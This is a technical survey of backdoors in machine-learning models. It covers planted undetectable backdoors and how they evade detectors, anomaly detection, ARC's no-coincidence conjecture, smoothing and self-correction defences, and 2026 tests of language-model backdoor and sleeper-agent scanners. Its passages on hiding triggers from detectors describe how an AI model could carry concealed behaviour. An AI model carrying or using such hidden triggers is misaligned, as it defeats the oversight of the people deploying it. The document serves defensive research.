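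Looking for unusual activity can fail even on a simple function. Thomas Read found a Boolean formula with a backdoor on exactly one of its 2ⁿ inputs. When the input is random, every gate in the formula receives each combination of input values at least one time in eight, so checking gates for rare combinations finds nothing. In a rewritten version of the formula, one part is active on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs, which would reveal the trigger. A defender may therefore have to rewrite a model before monitoring it.

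The Fourier network from the earlier sections is a harder case because it has no separate mechanism to detect. The key only reverses the signs of the cosines, which then look much like those for any ordinary input. The obfuscation theorem gives a stronger result, that for some circuits no fast examination of the computation can work.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found that detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks tested. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) itself has largely put mechanistic anomaly detection aside. According to its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture.

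### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a precise conjecture about a related question: whether surprising behaviour always has an explanation in a model's internal structure. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* states the conjecture for reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits so that no two inputs give the same output. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

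With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit would map about 1,024 of them to outputs that also end in ten zeros. The probability that it maps none of them to such an output is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final ten zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier, which reads a circuit and a short piece of advice, such that:

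- for every circuit with the property, some advice makes the verifier accept;
- for 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice does.

If the second condition covered every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Allowing the verifier to be wrong about some circuits makes the conjecture much weaker. The advice then only has to identify structure that makes the property plausible, rather than prove that the circuit has it.

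*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) brings the conjecture closer to neural networks. A property is surprising only if random networks almost never have it, so they look for random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. For very wide, deep networks with suitably scaled weights, this happens exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. Tanh qualifies, and so does ReLU after subtracting a constant. With ordinary ReLU, outputs on different inputs become more alike as depth increases. For networks that qualify, they propose a new surprising property, that no input in a given set produces an all-negative output. They write that if the conjecture is false, we should expect to find inscrutable circuits inside AI models.

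The conjecture is only that an explanation exists, so a hard planted problem would not refute it. Planted secrets are short explanations. A list of the clique's vertices explains why a graph has too many edges, and the key explains why one vector flips nearly every decision of a Fourier network. Even the obfuscated circuit has an explanation, since anyone with the pseudorandom function's key and the random bits the attacker used could rebuild it. Hardness prevents someone who has only the finished model from finding the explanation.

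For this reason, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* also considers explanations built up during training. In its "train and explain" version, an algorithm watches the whole training process and may take about as long as training. This could get around both the planted problems and obfuscation, but it helps a model's buyer only if the supplier hands over an honest record of training. For the ReLU and Fourier networks, that record would have to cover how the random weights were drawn.

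### Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs

Recent work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concentrates on estimating the probability of a rare output without waiting to see one. In an example ARC uses, a model misbehaves only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Observing the misbehavior would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. If the structure is known, three million inputs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them.

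Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two ways to estimate the probability of a rare output on small transformers. One searches for inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects the estimate for the search. The other extrapolates from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Both did better than plain sampling, and the search method did best. However, it is also closer to looking for a trigger, which can be infeasible according to the hardness results.

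In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study networks with random weights without running any inputs through them. They calculate the approximate distribution of each layer's activity from that of the layer before, using averages, covariances and higher-order corrections. For networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, they compared this method with sampling 5,695 inputs, which takes similar computation. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The new method's error was under 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times smaller, about two in a million.

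The difficulty of detecting a planted secret limits any such method. Suppose planting a secret raises the probability of some output from one in a billion to one in a million. If a fast method could estimate that probability accurately on both honest and planted networks, comparing its estimate with a threshold would detect the planting. So if fast detection is impossible, any fast estimator must be wrong on nearly all of the honest networks or a large share of the planted ones. The results of Wu and colleagues are consistent with this, since their guarantees are averages over random weights. They expect that estimates for networks chosen by an adversary will require access to how the adversary chose them.

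Even a correct estimate of the risk on ordinary applications may not help against a deliberate trigger. If only one application in 10¹⁵ matches the secret pattern by accident, that risk is negligible, but a customer who has bought the pattern will match it every time.

### Smoothing the input

A defender can also try to disarm a backdoor without checking whether the model has one. The simplest method is smoothing, which adds separate random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common output.

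If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, a trigger of length L can change the share of yes votes by at most

2Φ(L/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is the total variation distance between noisy copies of the clean input and noisy copies of the triggered one. For a trigger a fifth as long as σ, it is 8 percentage points, so the result can't change if the clean input wins by more than 58 to 42. For a trigger as long as σ it is 38 points. For one twice as long it is 68, enough to overturn a unanimous vote.

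This bound holds for every classifier, however well its backdoor is hidden, so the theorems about undetectability don't rule out smoothing. But the defender has to know roughly how long the trigger can be, because too little noise doesn't disarm it and too much makes the model useless on clean inputs. An attacker who knows σ can use a longer trigger.

Smoothing works best when triggered inputs are isolated. If the trigger is a digital signature, noise spoils it, so nearly every noisy copy gets the original classifier's answer. But an attacker can also alter the answers on all the inputs around a chosen one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that the vote over noisy copies is then wrong, and that the altered region can be so small that the model's overall accuracy barely changes.

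Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that averaging a network's outputs over noisy copies of an input can neutralise a backdoor, but only under a smoothness assumption. Their Fourier network violates this assumption at the scale of its key. The key flips the output on noisy copies too, so a vote of 70 to 30 on the clean input becomes 30 to 70 on the triggered one. Noise much larger than the key forces the two votes close together, which leaves both near 50 to 50. Smoothing therefore can't disarm this backdoor without also making the classifier useless.

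### Weights that don't move

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that an attacker can also prevent a buyer from erasing a backdoor by training the model further on clean data. The attacker puts three copies of a yes-or-no network side by side and adds a layer that takes a majority vote. The copies always give the same answer. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy, and the other two still agree, so the majority stays the same. Gradient descent moves each weight according to how much a small change in it would alter the loss. Here that is zero for every weight, so further training changes nothing, whatever the data.

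The new network gives the same answers as the old one but has about three times as many weights and one more layer. Converting a network this way doesn't require the secret, so it doesn't make a hidden backdoor any easier to detect. But honest suppliers have little reason to sell a network that can't learn, and a buyer could easily spot the three identical copies, keep one and train it. The guarantee also covers only plain gradient descent on the loss, so it doesn't apply if the buyer adds noise to the weights.

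### Asking about random inputs instead

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues remove backdoors with random self-reduction, an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. For example, a program for adding numbers modulo n might be wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. All three steps are correct about 61 per cent of the time, so repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the right answer, even if the user doesn't know which inputs cause errors.

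A defender can compute the answer to a suspicious input from the model's answers to other inputs, each of which looks like a random draw from the usual distribution. An accurate model answers nearly all of those correctly, even if an attacker has corrupted its answers on the suspicious input and everything near it. The method assumes that the true answers to different inputs are related in a known way.

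In the simplest case, the true function is close to linear and the inputs are spread uniformly over a convex region. The defender draws two points on a straight line through the suspicious input, chosen so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. The defender then extends the line through the model's answers at those two points to estimate the answer at the suspicious input, repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input coordinates, n, and the defender needs no labelled data, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about n labelled examples.

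However, the method can magnify small errors by a factor of up to about 20n. In 1,000 dimensions, half of a ball's volume lies in an outer shell whose thickness is 0.07 per cent of the radius. Two random points on a line from the centre are therefore usually close together and far from the centre, so extrapolating to the centre turns a small error in either answer into a large one. To get an answer within $100 in this case, the defender needs a model that is accurate to half a cent on most inputs. If the true function is a polynomial of degree k, the same approach uses k + 1 points, and the error can grow by a factor of about (nk²)ᵏ, ignoring constants.

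A second method produces an entire clean model. It applies to functions of n signs, each +1 or −1, with all sign patterns equally likely. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of signs, and the method assumes that every non-zero weight in the true function is fairly large. Suppose these weights are all at least 0.25 in absolute value, and the mean squared difference between the supplied model and the true function is below 1/64. That difference equals the sum of the squared differences in the weights, so each weight differs by less than 0.125. The products whose weights exceed 0.125 in absolute value in the supplied model are therefore exactly those with non-zero weights in the true function. A known algorithm finds these products by querying the model, and the defender estimates their weights from fresh, correctly labelled data. The supplied model only determines which products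 to use, and any sufficiently accurate model, backdoored or not, would give the same list.

The resulting model has almost the same distribution whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor, so it doesn't matter that nobody can detect one even with unlimited time. Both methods also treat the model as a black box, so obfuscating it makes no difference. They don't contradict the theorem about obfuscated circuits, because a pseudorandom function satisfies none of these assumptions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can work without some assumption about the data.

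In the game that Christiano and colleagues defined, the attacker chooses the original function and the input is drawn at random, whereas here the attacker can choose the input but has no control over the ground truth. The defender here can check the supplied model's accuracy on fresh labelled examples, but generally has to accept the assumption about the ground truth without checking it.

An untrusted model helps a defender most when the true function is hard to learn but the model's errors are easy to correct. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn yes-or-no functions that depend on only log₂ n of the n signs from random examples alone. But a defender can build a clean model in polynomial time from an untrusted one that is wrong on at most about 1/n² of inputs, ignoring constants. For n = 1,000, that is about one input in a million. Few classifiers are that accurate,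 and nobody has shown that decisions about loans or images follow such a simple rule.

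## What has to change for deep trained networks

Hardness theorems rely on assumptions about where a model's weights came from, and deep networks trained end to end violate nearly all of these assumptions. Methods that correct a model's answers instead need assumptions about the function the model should compute.

| What the proofs assume | Deep trained networks | What a new result would need |
|---|---|---|
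| A known null distribution of weights | Nobody can write the distribution down | A description of honest weights, or a proof that works without one |
| Features that stay random | Training changes every layer | A proof that the key still works after training |
| One hidden layer | The trigger's effect has to pass through many layers | A lower bound on how much of it reaches the output |
| A tamperer who controls only the random numbers | A supplier can also edit the trained weights | A reduction that imitates the editing without knowing the secret |
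| Sizes that tend to infinity | Layers of fixed and sometimes small size | An explicit limit on the advantage at a given size and running time |

A tamperer can plant a secret before or after training, and what remains to be proved depends on the timing. A secret planted in the random starting weights stays hard to detect after honest training, so the proof doesn't require knowing the distribution of trained weights, but it still has to show that the trigger works after training. If the tamperer edits a trained network instead, anyone can measure whether the trigger works, but proving that the edit is undetectable requires a null distribution, meaning a distribution of honestly trained weights. The recent attacks on deep image classifiers edit trained networks, so their main difficulty is the lack of a null distribution.

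### When the attack is unknown

Knowing the exact distribution of clean data isn't enough to detect a backdoor if the defender knows nothing about the attack. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, study an attacker who replaces some of the training data before honest training. The replacement data can come from any distribution far enough from the clean one in total variation distance. The detector normally sees the trained model and some clean data, but they strengthen their negative result by giving it the whole training set and the exact clean distribution.

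If there are infinitely many possible training examples, then for every such detector there is some clean distribution and some attack for which it does no better than guessing. If the number of possible examples is finite, the detector needs a training set roughly as large as the square root of that number. To see why, suppose clean images are drawn evenly from all possible images, and the attacker draws from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of them. Both kinds of training set look like random images, and the only clue is that repeats appear sooner in the smaller pool. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images, so an advantage of 0.8 would take at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the same formula gives about 60 training examples.

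This obstacle is a shortage of data, so more computing time doesn't help. Under the theorem, the attacker can also respond to the detector. Goldwasser and colleagues' attacks instead defeat every fast detector at once, including those designed with full knowledge of the method. Pichler and colleagues illustrate the difference with points in a plane and a detector that examines them along one direction. An attacker who knows that direction changes about half the points without altering the distribution along it, so the detector finds nothing unusual. Along the perpendicular direction, the changed points would lie about seven standard deviations from where they should be.

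Detection becomes possible when there are fewer possibilities to consider. With 100 possible training examples and a tenth of the data replaced, Pichler and colleagues guarantee an error rate of at most 10 per cent from about 3.8 million examples. They also show that a detector with the training set and enough clean data can do almost as well as one that knows both distributions if and only if it is possible to learn, for the allowed pairs of distributions, to recognise data from an unfamiliar source. A defender should therefore specify either the kind of attack or the way honest suppliers train.

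### A noised copy as the null distribution

Choudhary and colleagues use noised copies of one clean image classifier as their null distribution. The backdoored versions contain the same kind of noise plus a sparse spike.

The theorem covers the fully connected layers at the end of a classifier, where each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. The rest of the network, called the encoder, turns an image into a list of features and stays unchanged. Let d be the number of inputs to a fully connected layer, t the number of its neurons whose weights change, and k the number of non-zero coordinates in the secret direction. If the spike in each layer is much weaker than k√(log d / t), and sparse PCA is hard in that range, the advantage of every polynomial-time test tends to zero. The theorem also requires the number of edited layers to stay fixed as the layers widen.

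The theorem therefore gives little information about depth. Two of the three architectures tested, the convolutional network ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, have only one fully connected layer of this kind. For one layer, the proof is essentially the same as for the ReLU network, except that each sparse PCA sample is added to a neuron's trained weights instead of replacing them.

The experiments used these two architectures and a smaller convolutional network on photographs, house numbers and traffic signs. The backdoor reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points in the vision transformers and by 5.9 to 9.1 points in the other networks. Together, these results span a wider range than the 1.5 to 8 points reported in the paper's abstract. The trigger produced the chosen class for 61 to 99.6 per cent of images, depending on the network and task.

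Averaged over nine settings, the detectors' advantages were 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, for an overall mean of 0.12. These averages ignore the sign of each difference, so even a useless detector scores above zero. With ten backdoored and ten reference models per setting, a detector that flagged 30 per cent of models at random would average about 0.16. With signs included, Neural Cleanse averages −0.01 and UNICORN 0.14. UNICORN therefore seems to do better than chance in some settings, including two where its advantage was 0.50.

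### Must a detector accept the noised copies?

As discussed earlier, a detector could flag the noise itself, which honest suppliers don't normally add. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, which offers a conjecture but no proof for its own attack, similarly objects that the noised weights no longer follow a naturally occurring distribution. Choudhary and colleagues reply that a sound detector must pass any model that classifies inputs as a clean one does.

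In the experiments, the copies agreed with the originals on 97.2 to 99.97 per cent of test images. This agreement alone wouldn't rule out a backdoor, which is designed to affect only rare inputs. But the backdoored version's trigger also worked about as often on the copies as on the originals, so it is reasonable to call the copies clean.

The weakness of the reply is that a buyer's detector only has to be right about the models that suppliers actually offer. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of noised models, with or without a backdoor, but only 1 per cent of ordinary honest ones. Its advantage is 0 in the theorem's comparison, between noised models with and without a backdoor, but 0.94 in the market, where the comparison is between backdoored noised models and ordinary honest ones. In general, a fast detector's advantage at telling backdoored models from ordinary honest ones can exceed its advantage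 at recognising the noise only by an amount that tends to zero. The theorem therefore protects an attacker in practice only if the noise is hard to recognise, which Choudhary and colleagues neither prove nor test.

There are reasons to expect the noise to be recognisable. Only some neurons receive it, so their weights may look different from their neighbours'. Honest weights in a final layer also have limited freedom, because fitting that layer to fixed features with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, has a single best solution. But honest training often stops before reaching that solution, and some suppliers might add noise for legitimate reasons, such as protecting private training data.

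The reply is therefore convincing for a public repository that accepts models from anyone and has to judge them by their behaviour. It is much weaker for a buyer who commissions a model and can require that the supplier add no noise after training.

### Which spikes the theorem covers

The sparse PCA assumption in Choudhary and colleagues allows k to be as large as √d, which is slightly too high, because some spikes that are hard to detect under the assumption are then easy to detect. At k = √d, the stated limit on the spike is √(log d) times the ordinary PCA threshold of √(d/t), so the gap between them widens as d grows. Suppose d and t are both 4,096 and k is 64. A spike of 2 is below the stated limit of 2.88, but it raises the largest eigenvalue from about 4 to about 4.5, which is many times more than chance variation does.

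The assumption is plausible if k is a smaller fixed power of d, because the limit then falls below the PCA threshold once d is large enough. For a given d, k has to be below about √(d / log d), ignoring constants. ResNet-18 has 512 inputs to its final layer, so k would have to be below about 9, but the experiments used k = 22.

A much larger problem is the strength of the spikes in the tested models:

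| | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the layer, d | 4,096 | 512 | 384 |
| Non-zero coordinates, k | 32 | 22 | 19 |
| Neurons changed, t | 39 | 10 | 10 |
| Exhaustive search threshold | 2.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Ordinary PCA threshold | 10 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Theorem's stated limit | 15 | 17 | 15 |
| Spike in the experiments | 4,100–16,400 | 9,200–25,600 | 6,400–12,500 |

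The thresholds leave out constants, but constants can't explain spikes that are hundreds of times too strong. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the experiments are compatible with the theorem's asymptotic condition because the ratio of spike strength to k doesn't grow systematically with d. Three layer widths are too few to establish that the ratio doesn't grow. The condition also requires the spike to become negligible compared with the limit as d grows, which a roughly constant ratio to k doesn't show.

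In the theorem, the detector knows the original weights. For ResNet-18, subtracting them from a model's weights would leave a difference whose squared length is, on average, 19 to 51 times as large for a backdoored model as for a reference model. Even measuring accuracy would often be enough to detect the backdoor. On house numbers, the ResNet-18 reference models averaged 94.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the backdoored models averaged 85.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. By a rough calculation, flagging every model with accuracy below 93.5 per cent gives an advantage of about 0.9. A buyer who doesn't know what accuracy to expect couldn't rely on this test, but no fast test should do so well if the theorem covers these models. The experiments show that three existing detectors often miss this backdoor, but those results provide no evidence about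 the theorem.

Weaker spikes would bring the models within the theorem's range but leave little for complexity theory to explain. For ResNet-18 and the vision transformer, exhaustive search can detect spikes about half as strong as the weakest that ordinary PCA can detect. Ten neurons provide so few samples that no test, even with unlimited time, can detect spikes much weaker than that.

### Getting a signal through several layers

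A trigger's effect must also reach the output, which makes the trigger harder to hide. Choudhary and colleagues prove that the effect passes through a hidden layer under conditions that include a minimum level of activity in the changed neurons. Their bound is positive only if the spike is stronger than about 1/c², where c is the share of clean inputs on which each changed neuron is active. If each changed neuron is active on half of clean inputs, the threshold is about 4.

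In the small convolutional network, however, the least active tenth of these neurons responded to at most 1.1 per cent of the photographs and 1.5 per cent of the house numbers. With those values of c, the proof requires spikes above about 8,300 and 4,400 respectively, but they must be well below 15 to be undetectable. The bound is pessimistic, and choosing more active neurons would help, but for a theorem about deep networks, the spikes have to meet both conditions in every edited layer.

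The proof also has a gap when the attack edits more than one layer. The second layer's secret direction involves only neurons that the attack changed in the first, and a detector with access to the original weights can identify those neurons. Suppose the second layer has 4,096 inputs, 32 of which come from changed neurons, and the attack plants a spike of 5 across 32 of the second layer's own neurons, with k = 16. The spike is below the stated limit of about 8. Summing the squares of all the weight changes in those 32 second-layer neurons gives an advantage of only about 0.12, but restricting the sum to the 32 inputs from changed neurons raises it to about 0.85.

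According to the proof, no fast detector can recover the second direction from the first layer's weights, but this test doesn't have to recover it. A correct proof for several layers has to account for everything a detector can learn from the layers together. Of the tested networks, only the small convolutional one has two fully connected layers, so the gap in the proof doesn't affect the single-layer result for the others.

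### The cost of freezing the first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues don't need to know the distribution of trained weights, because their tamperer changes only the random numbers in a frozen first layer and trains the rest honestly. If the tampered and untampered first layers have nearly identical distributions, the complete networks do too.

In return, the network has to meet the three constraints described earlier. The requirement for whole-number inputs is easy to meet, but a frozen Gaussian layer that compresses its input is less common, and standard image classifiers learn their first layer instead. Bogdanov and colleagues note that such frozen layers approximately preserve distances and resemble established random-feature methods. They suspect that other random compressing matrices would also work, but leave the question open.

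The key keeps some value even if training changes the layer slightly. Suppose the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, and later training moves every weight by about a millionth, in directions unrelated to the key. The outputs that the key should bring almost to zero rise from about 10⁻²⁸ to about 10⁻⁴. Without the key, the best known fast algorithm finds lists of signs that bring the outputs down only to about 10, ignoring constant factors, so the owner still has a large advantage. If training moves the weights by about 0.01, the outputs with the key rise to about 1 and the owner loses most of that advantage.

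The most restrictive condition is that the later layers must keep distinct points apart. No continuous function from 100 numbers to ten class scores can do this, because reducing 100 dimensions to ten forces some distinct points to share the same scores. The theorem therefore suits networks that output many features, such as those that compare images, and excludes ordinary classifiers with a few classes.

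Depth also weakens the guarantee. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. If it shrinks them a hundredfold, each layer can distort distances by a factor of up to 100, not counting the effect of its weights. Fourteen such layers could distort distances by a factor of up to 10²⁸, more than the guaranteed strength of about 10²⁷ in the earlier example. The backdoor might still work well, because real distortion is usually far below the worst case, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

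### Whether training helps the defender

Training can make a backdoor harder to detect. An unusually large eigenvalue is good evidence of a planted direction in a layer of random weights, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* points out that in a trained layer it could equally be a feature the network has learned. Training also creates weaknesses that nobody planted. In one of that paper's tests, the trigger made a backdoored vision transformer mistake cars for trucks 95 per cent of the time, but it also caused this mistake 91 per cent of the time in the clean network.

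However, the missing null distribution is a bigger problem for someone proving hardness than for someone building a detector. A proof of undetectability has to cover every fast test, so one overlooked regularity in honest weights can invalidate it, whereas a detector needs only one regularity that tampering disturbs. A defender who can train honest models can measure a test's false alarm rate without knowing their full distribution. If a test raises no alarms on 300 independently trained honest models, its false alarm rate on models trained that way is probably below 1 per cent. Training that many models is expensive, though, and many buyers depend on suppliers because they can't train such models themselves.

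Better theories of training could reduce that burden. The Alignment Project's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from a fund hosted by AISI, describes a significant gap between typical training and its theoretical models. One of its questions is whether a few large-scale quantities, such as the spectra of weight matrices, could predict how training turns out. With reliable predictions of those spectra, a defender could tell which eigenvalues are suspicious. The predictions wouldn't be enough to prove undetectability, because two distributions can have the same spectrum and differ in other ways. Another question in the agenda is when the trained weights are enough to interpret a model's behaviour and when interpretation requires knowing how training went.

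A related open question on AISI's list is whether further training removes backdoors. The results are mixed. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the fully connected layers on about 390 to 730 clean images for 20 passes. On house numbers, the trigger's success rate fell from 80 to 3 per cent for ResNet-18 but only from 76 to 71 per cent for the small convolutional network. On photographs, it stayed above 99 per cent for the small convolutional network and the vision transformer. Accuracy recovered quickly even where the backdoor survived, so recovered accuracy doesn't show that the model is safe.

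Replacing the edited layer might work better. The final layer of ResNet-18 has only 5,120 weights for ten classes, and a buyer with enough labelled images could fit a new one to the untouched encoder. The trigger should then produce the chosen class about as often as it did on a clean ResNet-18, which was 1 to 3 per cent of the time. Choudhary and colleagues didn't test this, and a new final layer wouldn't help against a backdoor in the encoder.

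AISI also asks for a way to plant undetectable backdoors that requires less special structure than the cosines in the Fourier network. Bogdanov and colleagues partly provide one. Their proof needs no cosines, but the frozen layer and the constraints on later layers are also special structure.

AISI also asks whether any natural class of functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. If deep trained networks formed such a class, a defender could flag sufficiently rare, randomly chosen triggers at run time even if nobody could detect the backdoor from the weights.

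### What would settle the question

The most promising way to prove a theorem about deep networks is probably to plant the secret in the starting weights and show that the key survives training.

How hard this is depends on the secret. In the Fourier network, a key that changes 64 inputs has length 16. Suppose training also adjusts the first layer, moving each weight by about 0.01 in a direction unrelated to the key. Adding the key then reverses the cosines at about 60 per cent of full strength, averaged over many neurons. If each weight moves by about 0.03, only about 1 per cent of the effect remains. The starting weights have a typical size of 1, so a change of a few per cent removes nearly all of the key's effect. A sparse spike is less fragile because it depends only on the variance of the weights, but the weak spikes that are hard to detect also need large triggers. A proof might therefore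 start with very wide networks, where training can succeed while barely moving each weight.

A convincing theorem would specify a standard architecture, a public training recipe that adjusts every layer, and a tamperer who controls only the starting weights. It would prove that, after training, someone with the key can change the output on most inputs, while no fast algorithm that has the network but not the key can do nearly as well with input changes of the same size.

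It would also give numbers, such as an advantage below 0.01 for any detector limited to 2⁸⁰ steps on layers of 4,096 neurons. Planted clique can't currently supply these, because the conjecture is normally stated only for the limit of large graphs. Choudhary and colleagues note that an explicit bound on the advantage would need an explicit version of the conjecture. Lattice assumptions are better suited to this, because cryptographers already estimate how much computation attacks need at particular sizes.

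If the tamperer edits the network after training, the theorem would have to compare the edited network with those that honest suppliers produce. It could use noised networks as the reference if a separate proof showed that no fast test can tell them from ordinary ones.

A refutation would also depend on when the attacker inserts the secret. If the secret is in the starting weights and the hardness assumption holds, no fast detector can succeed, so a refutation would have to show that training destroys every key weak enough to hide. If the attacker edits the network after training, a refutation would only need a fast test that reliably separates edited networks from honest ones, with its false alarms measured on honest models that weren't used to design it.

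Experiments could give early evidence about whether planted secrets survive training. Researchers could plant secrets below the known detection thresholds in the starting weights of networks of increasing width, train every layer, and compare the key with random vectors of the same length. A theorem of this kind would look unlikely if the key's advantage disappeared at every width, but an advantage that persisted or grew with width would be a good reason to look for a proof.

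## How to read a detector's test results beside a lower bound

In 2026, several detectors had an advantage of about 0.8 in tests on language models, although according to the hardness theorems, detecting a backdoor can be infeasible. The two findings are compatible because they concern different backdoors. The theorems cover pairs of distributions that the attacker chose to hide the backdoor as well as possible, whereas a test measures how well one detector does on a different pair. Testers usually plant triggers by ordinary means, such as poisoning training examples or editing a few neurons, and don't try to hide the traces.

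A fast detector would refute a theorem's hardness assumption if it kept its advantage on the theorem's own networks as they grew. The theorem's prediction that detectors will fail applies in practice only if attackers use its method of planting or one that is equally well hidden. A detector's results can depend heavily on the attack. Existing detectors had a mean advantage of only 0.12 against the attack that Choudhary and colleagues designed to be hard to detect.

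### Looking for edited neurons

*Lazare, veni foras*, published by Microsoft researchers in November, reports the best-documented white-box test of 2026. The researchers planted backdoors in 114 copies of language models by editing a few neurons in each, and also included 103 unedited public models. The edited copies came from three base models, with two kinds of trigger for each base model. The detectors could not compare a model with its original version.

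The researchers first used two large language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as auditors. In each session, the auditor had up to two hours to inspect one model's weights and run the model, with no hint about the trigger or where to look. Astra flagged 83 of the 114 edited models and 1 of the 103 clean ones, but gave no decision on the other 102 clean models. Opus 5.5 flagged 64 edited models and 2 clean ones, and wrongly declared 47 edited models clean.

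They then built a much cheaper detector from five measurements of the neurons in the model's last layer. Each neuron has three lists of weights. Two determine how strongly it responds, and the third determines what it adds to the output. Studying how language models identified edited copies suggested two of the measurements:

- whether the product of some neuron's three list lengths is unusually large or small for its layer;
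- whether some neuron ranks near the top or bottom of its layer on all three lengths.

The other three come from knowing how the edit works. They all examine the neuron with the longest output list:

- how long that list is compared with those of other neurons;
- whether the neuron's two input lists point in the same direction;
- whether its output list points towards a single token, which is a word or part of a word.

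The researchers combined the five scores using logistic regression, which they fitted on 151 models and tested on the other 66. The regression flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4 per cent) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7 per cent), so its distinguishing advantage was 0.914 − 0.097, or about 0.82. The three scores based on knowledge of the edit gave an advantage of 0.70 on their own, and the other two gave 0.59 because they flagged nearly a third of clean models.

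### Comparing a model with its original

A defender who has the original weights can compare them with the current ones. Microsoft recommends this because legitimate further training changes weights broadly, while edits like these make large changes to a few neurons (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also found that comparing a model's neurons with those of its base version helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

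Poisoned training data produces broader changes, but these can still be detectable. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested updates to a 270-million-parameter language model. The backdoored updates made the model write code that contacted the wrong web host. A script compared each update with the base model and produced a single page listing the tokens that the weight change affected most. A language model then read the page alongside a description of what the update was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones, an advantage of 0.83, and correctly described the change in all 40 backdoored updates it flagged.

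The same method found none of 12 backdoors that changed one character of the host's name, and none of 48 backdoored adapters, which are updates in the form of small added matrices. Reading the weights wasn't clearly the best approach even where it worked. When the language model was instead given the changes each update made to the base model's outputs on six ordinary tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoors apparently affected the model's predictions slightly even without the trigger.

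The same detector can succeed or fail depending on how the attacker plants the backdoor. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), GPT-6 Astra read weights as plain text and couldn't run code. In all ten runs, it picked out a model that was poisoned during training. When a clean model was instead poisoned afterwards with a little extra training, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early. The extra training made only small changes, spread across all the weights.

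### Reconstructing the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Microsoft scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise poisoned training examples.

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it generate text under 510 different sampling settings. The text often includes poisoned examples, complete with the trigger.
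2. Find fragments that recur in this text.
3. Put each fragment in front of some ordinary questions. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from usual, and the model processes it almost independently of the question. Keep the ten fragments that best fit this pattern.
4. Raise an alarm if any of the ten changes the model's output enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat a fixed phrase when triggered and 5 of 6 that write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. It can find candidate triggers without being given the target behaviour, but its last step used a separate score for each of these two behaviours, and other kinds of backdoor would need their own scores.

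The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because approximate versions often work too. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The theorems' backdoors lack the features that the scanner depends on. A nearly correct digital signature fails, and an attacker who plants a secret in random starting weights adds no poisoned examples for the model to memorise.

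The scanner's approach can also fail on ordinary backdoors if the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger is obsessive enthusiasm about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it.

*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* summarises another method from the same researchers. They train a clean model to match the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. The method ranked the one relevant text second out of 512, but the texts ranked first and third were essentially noise.

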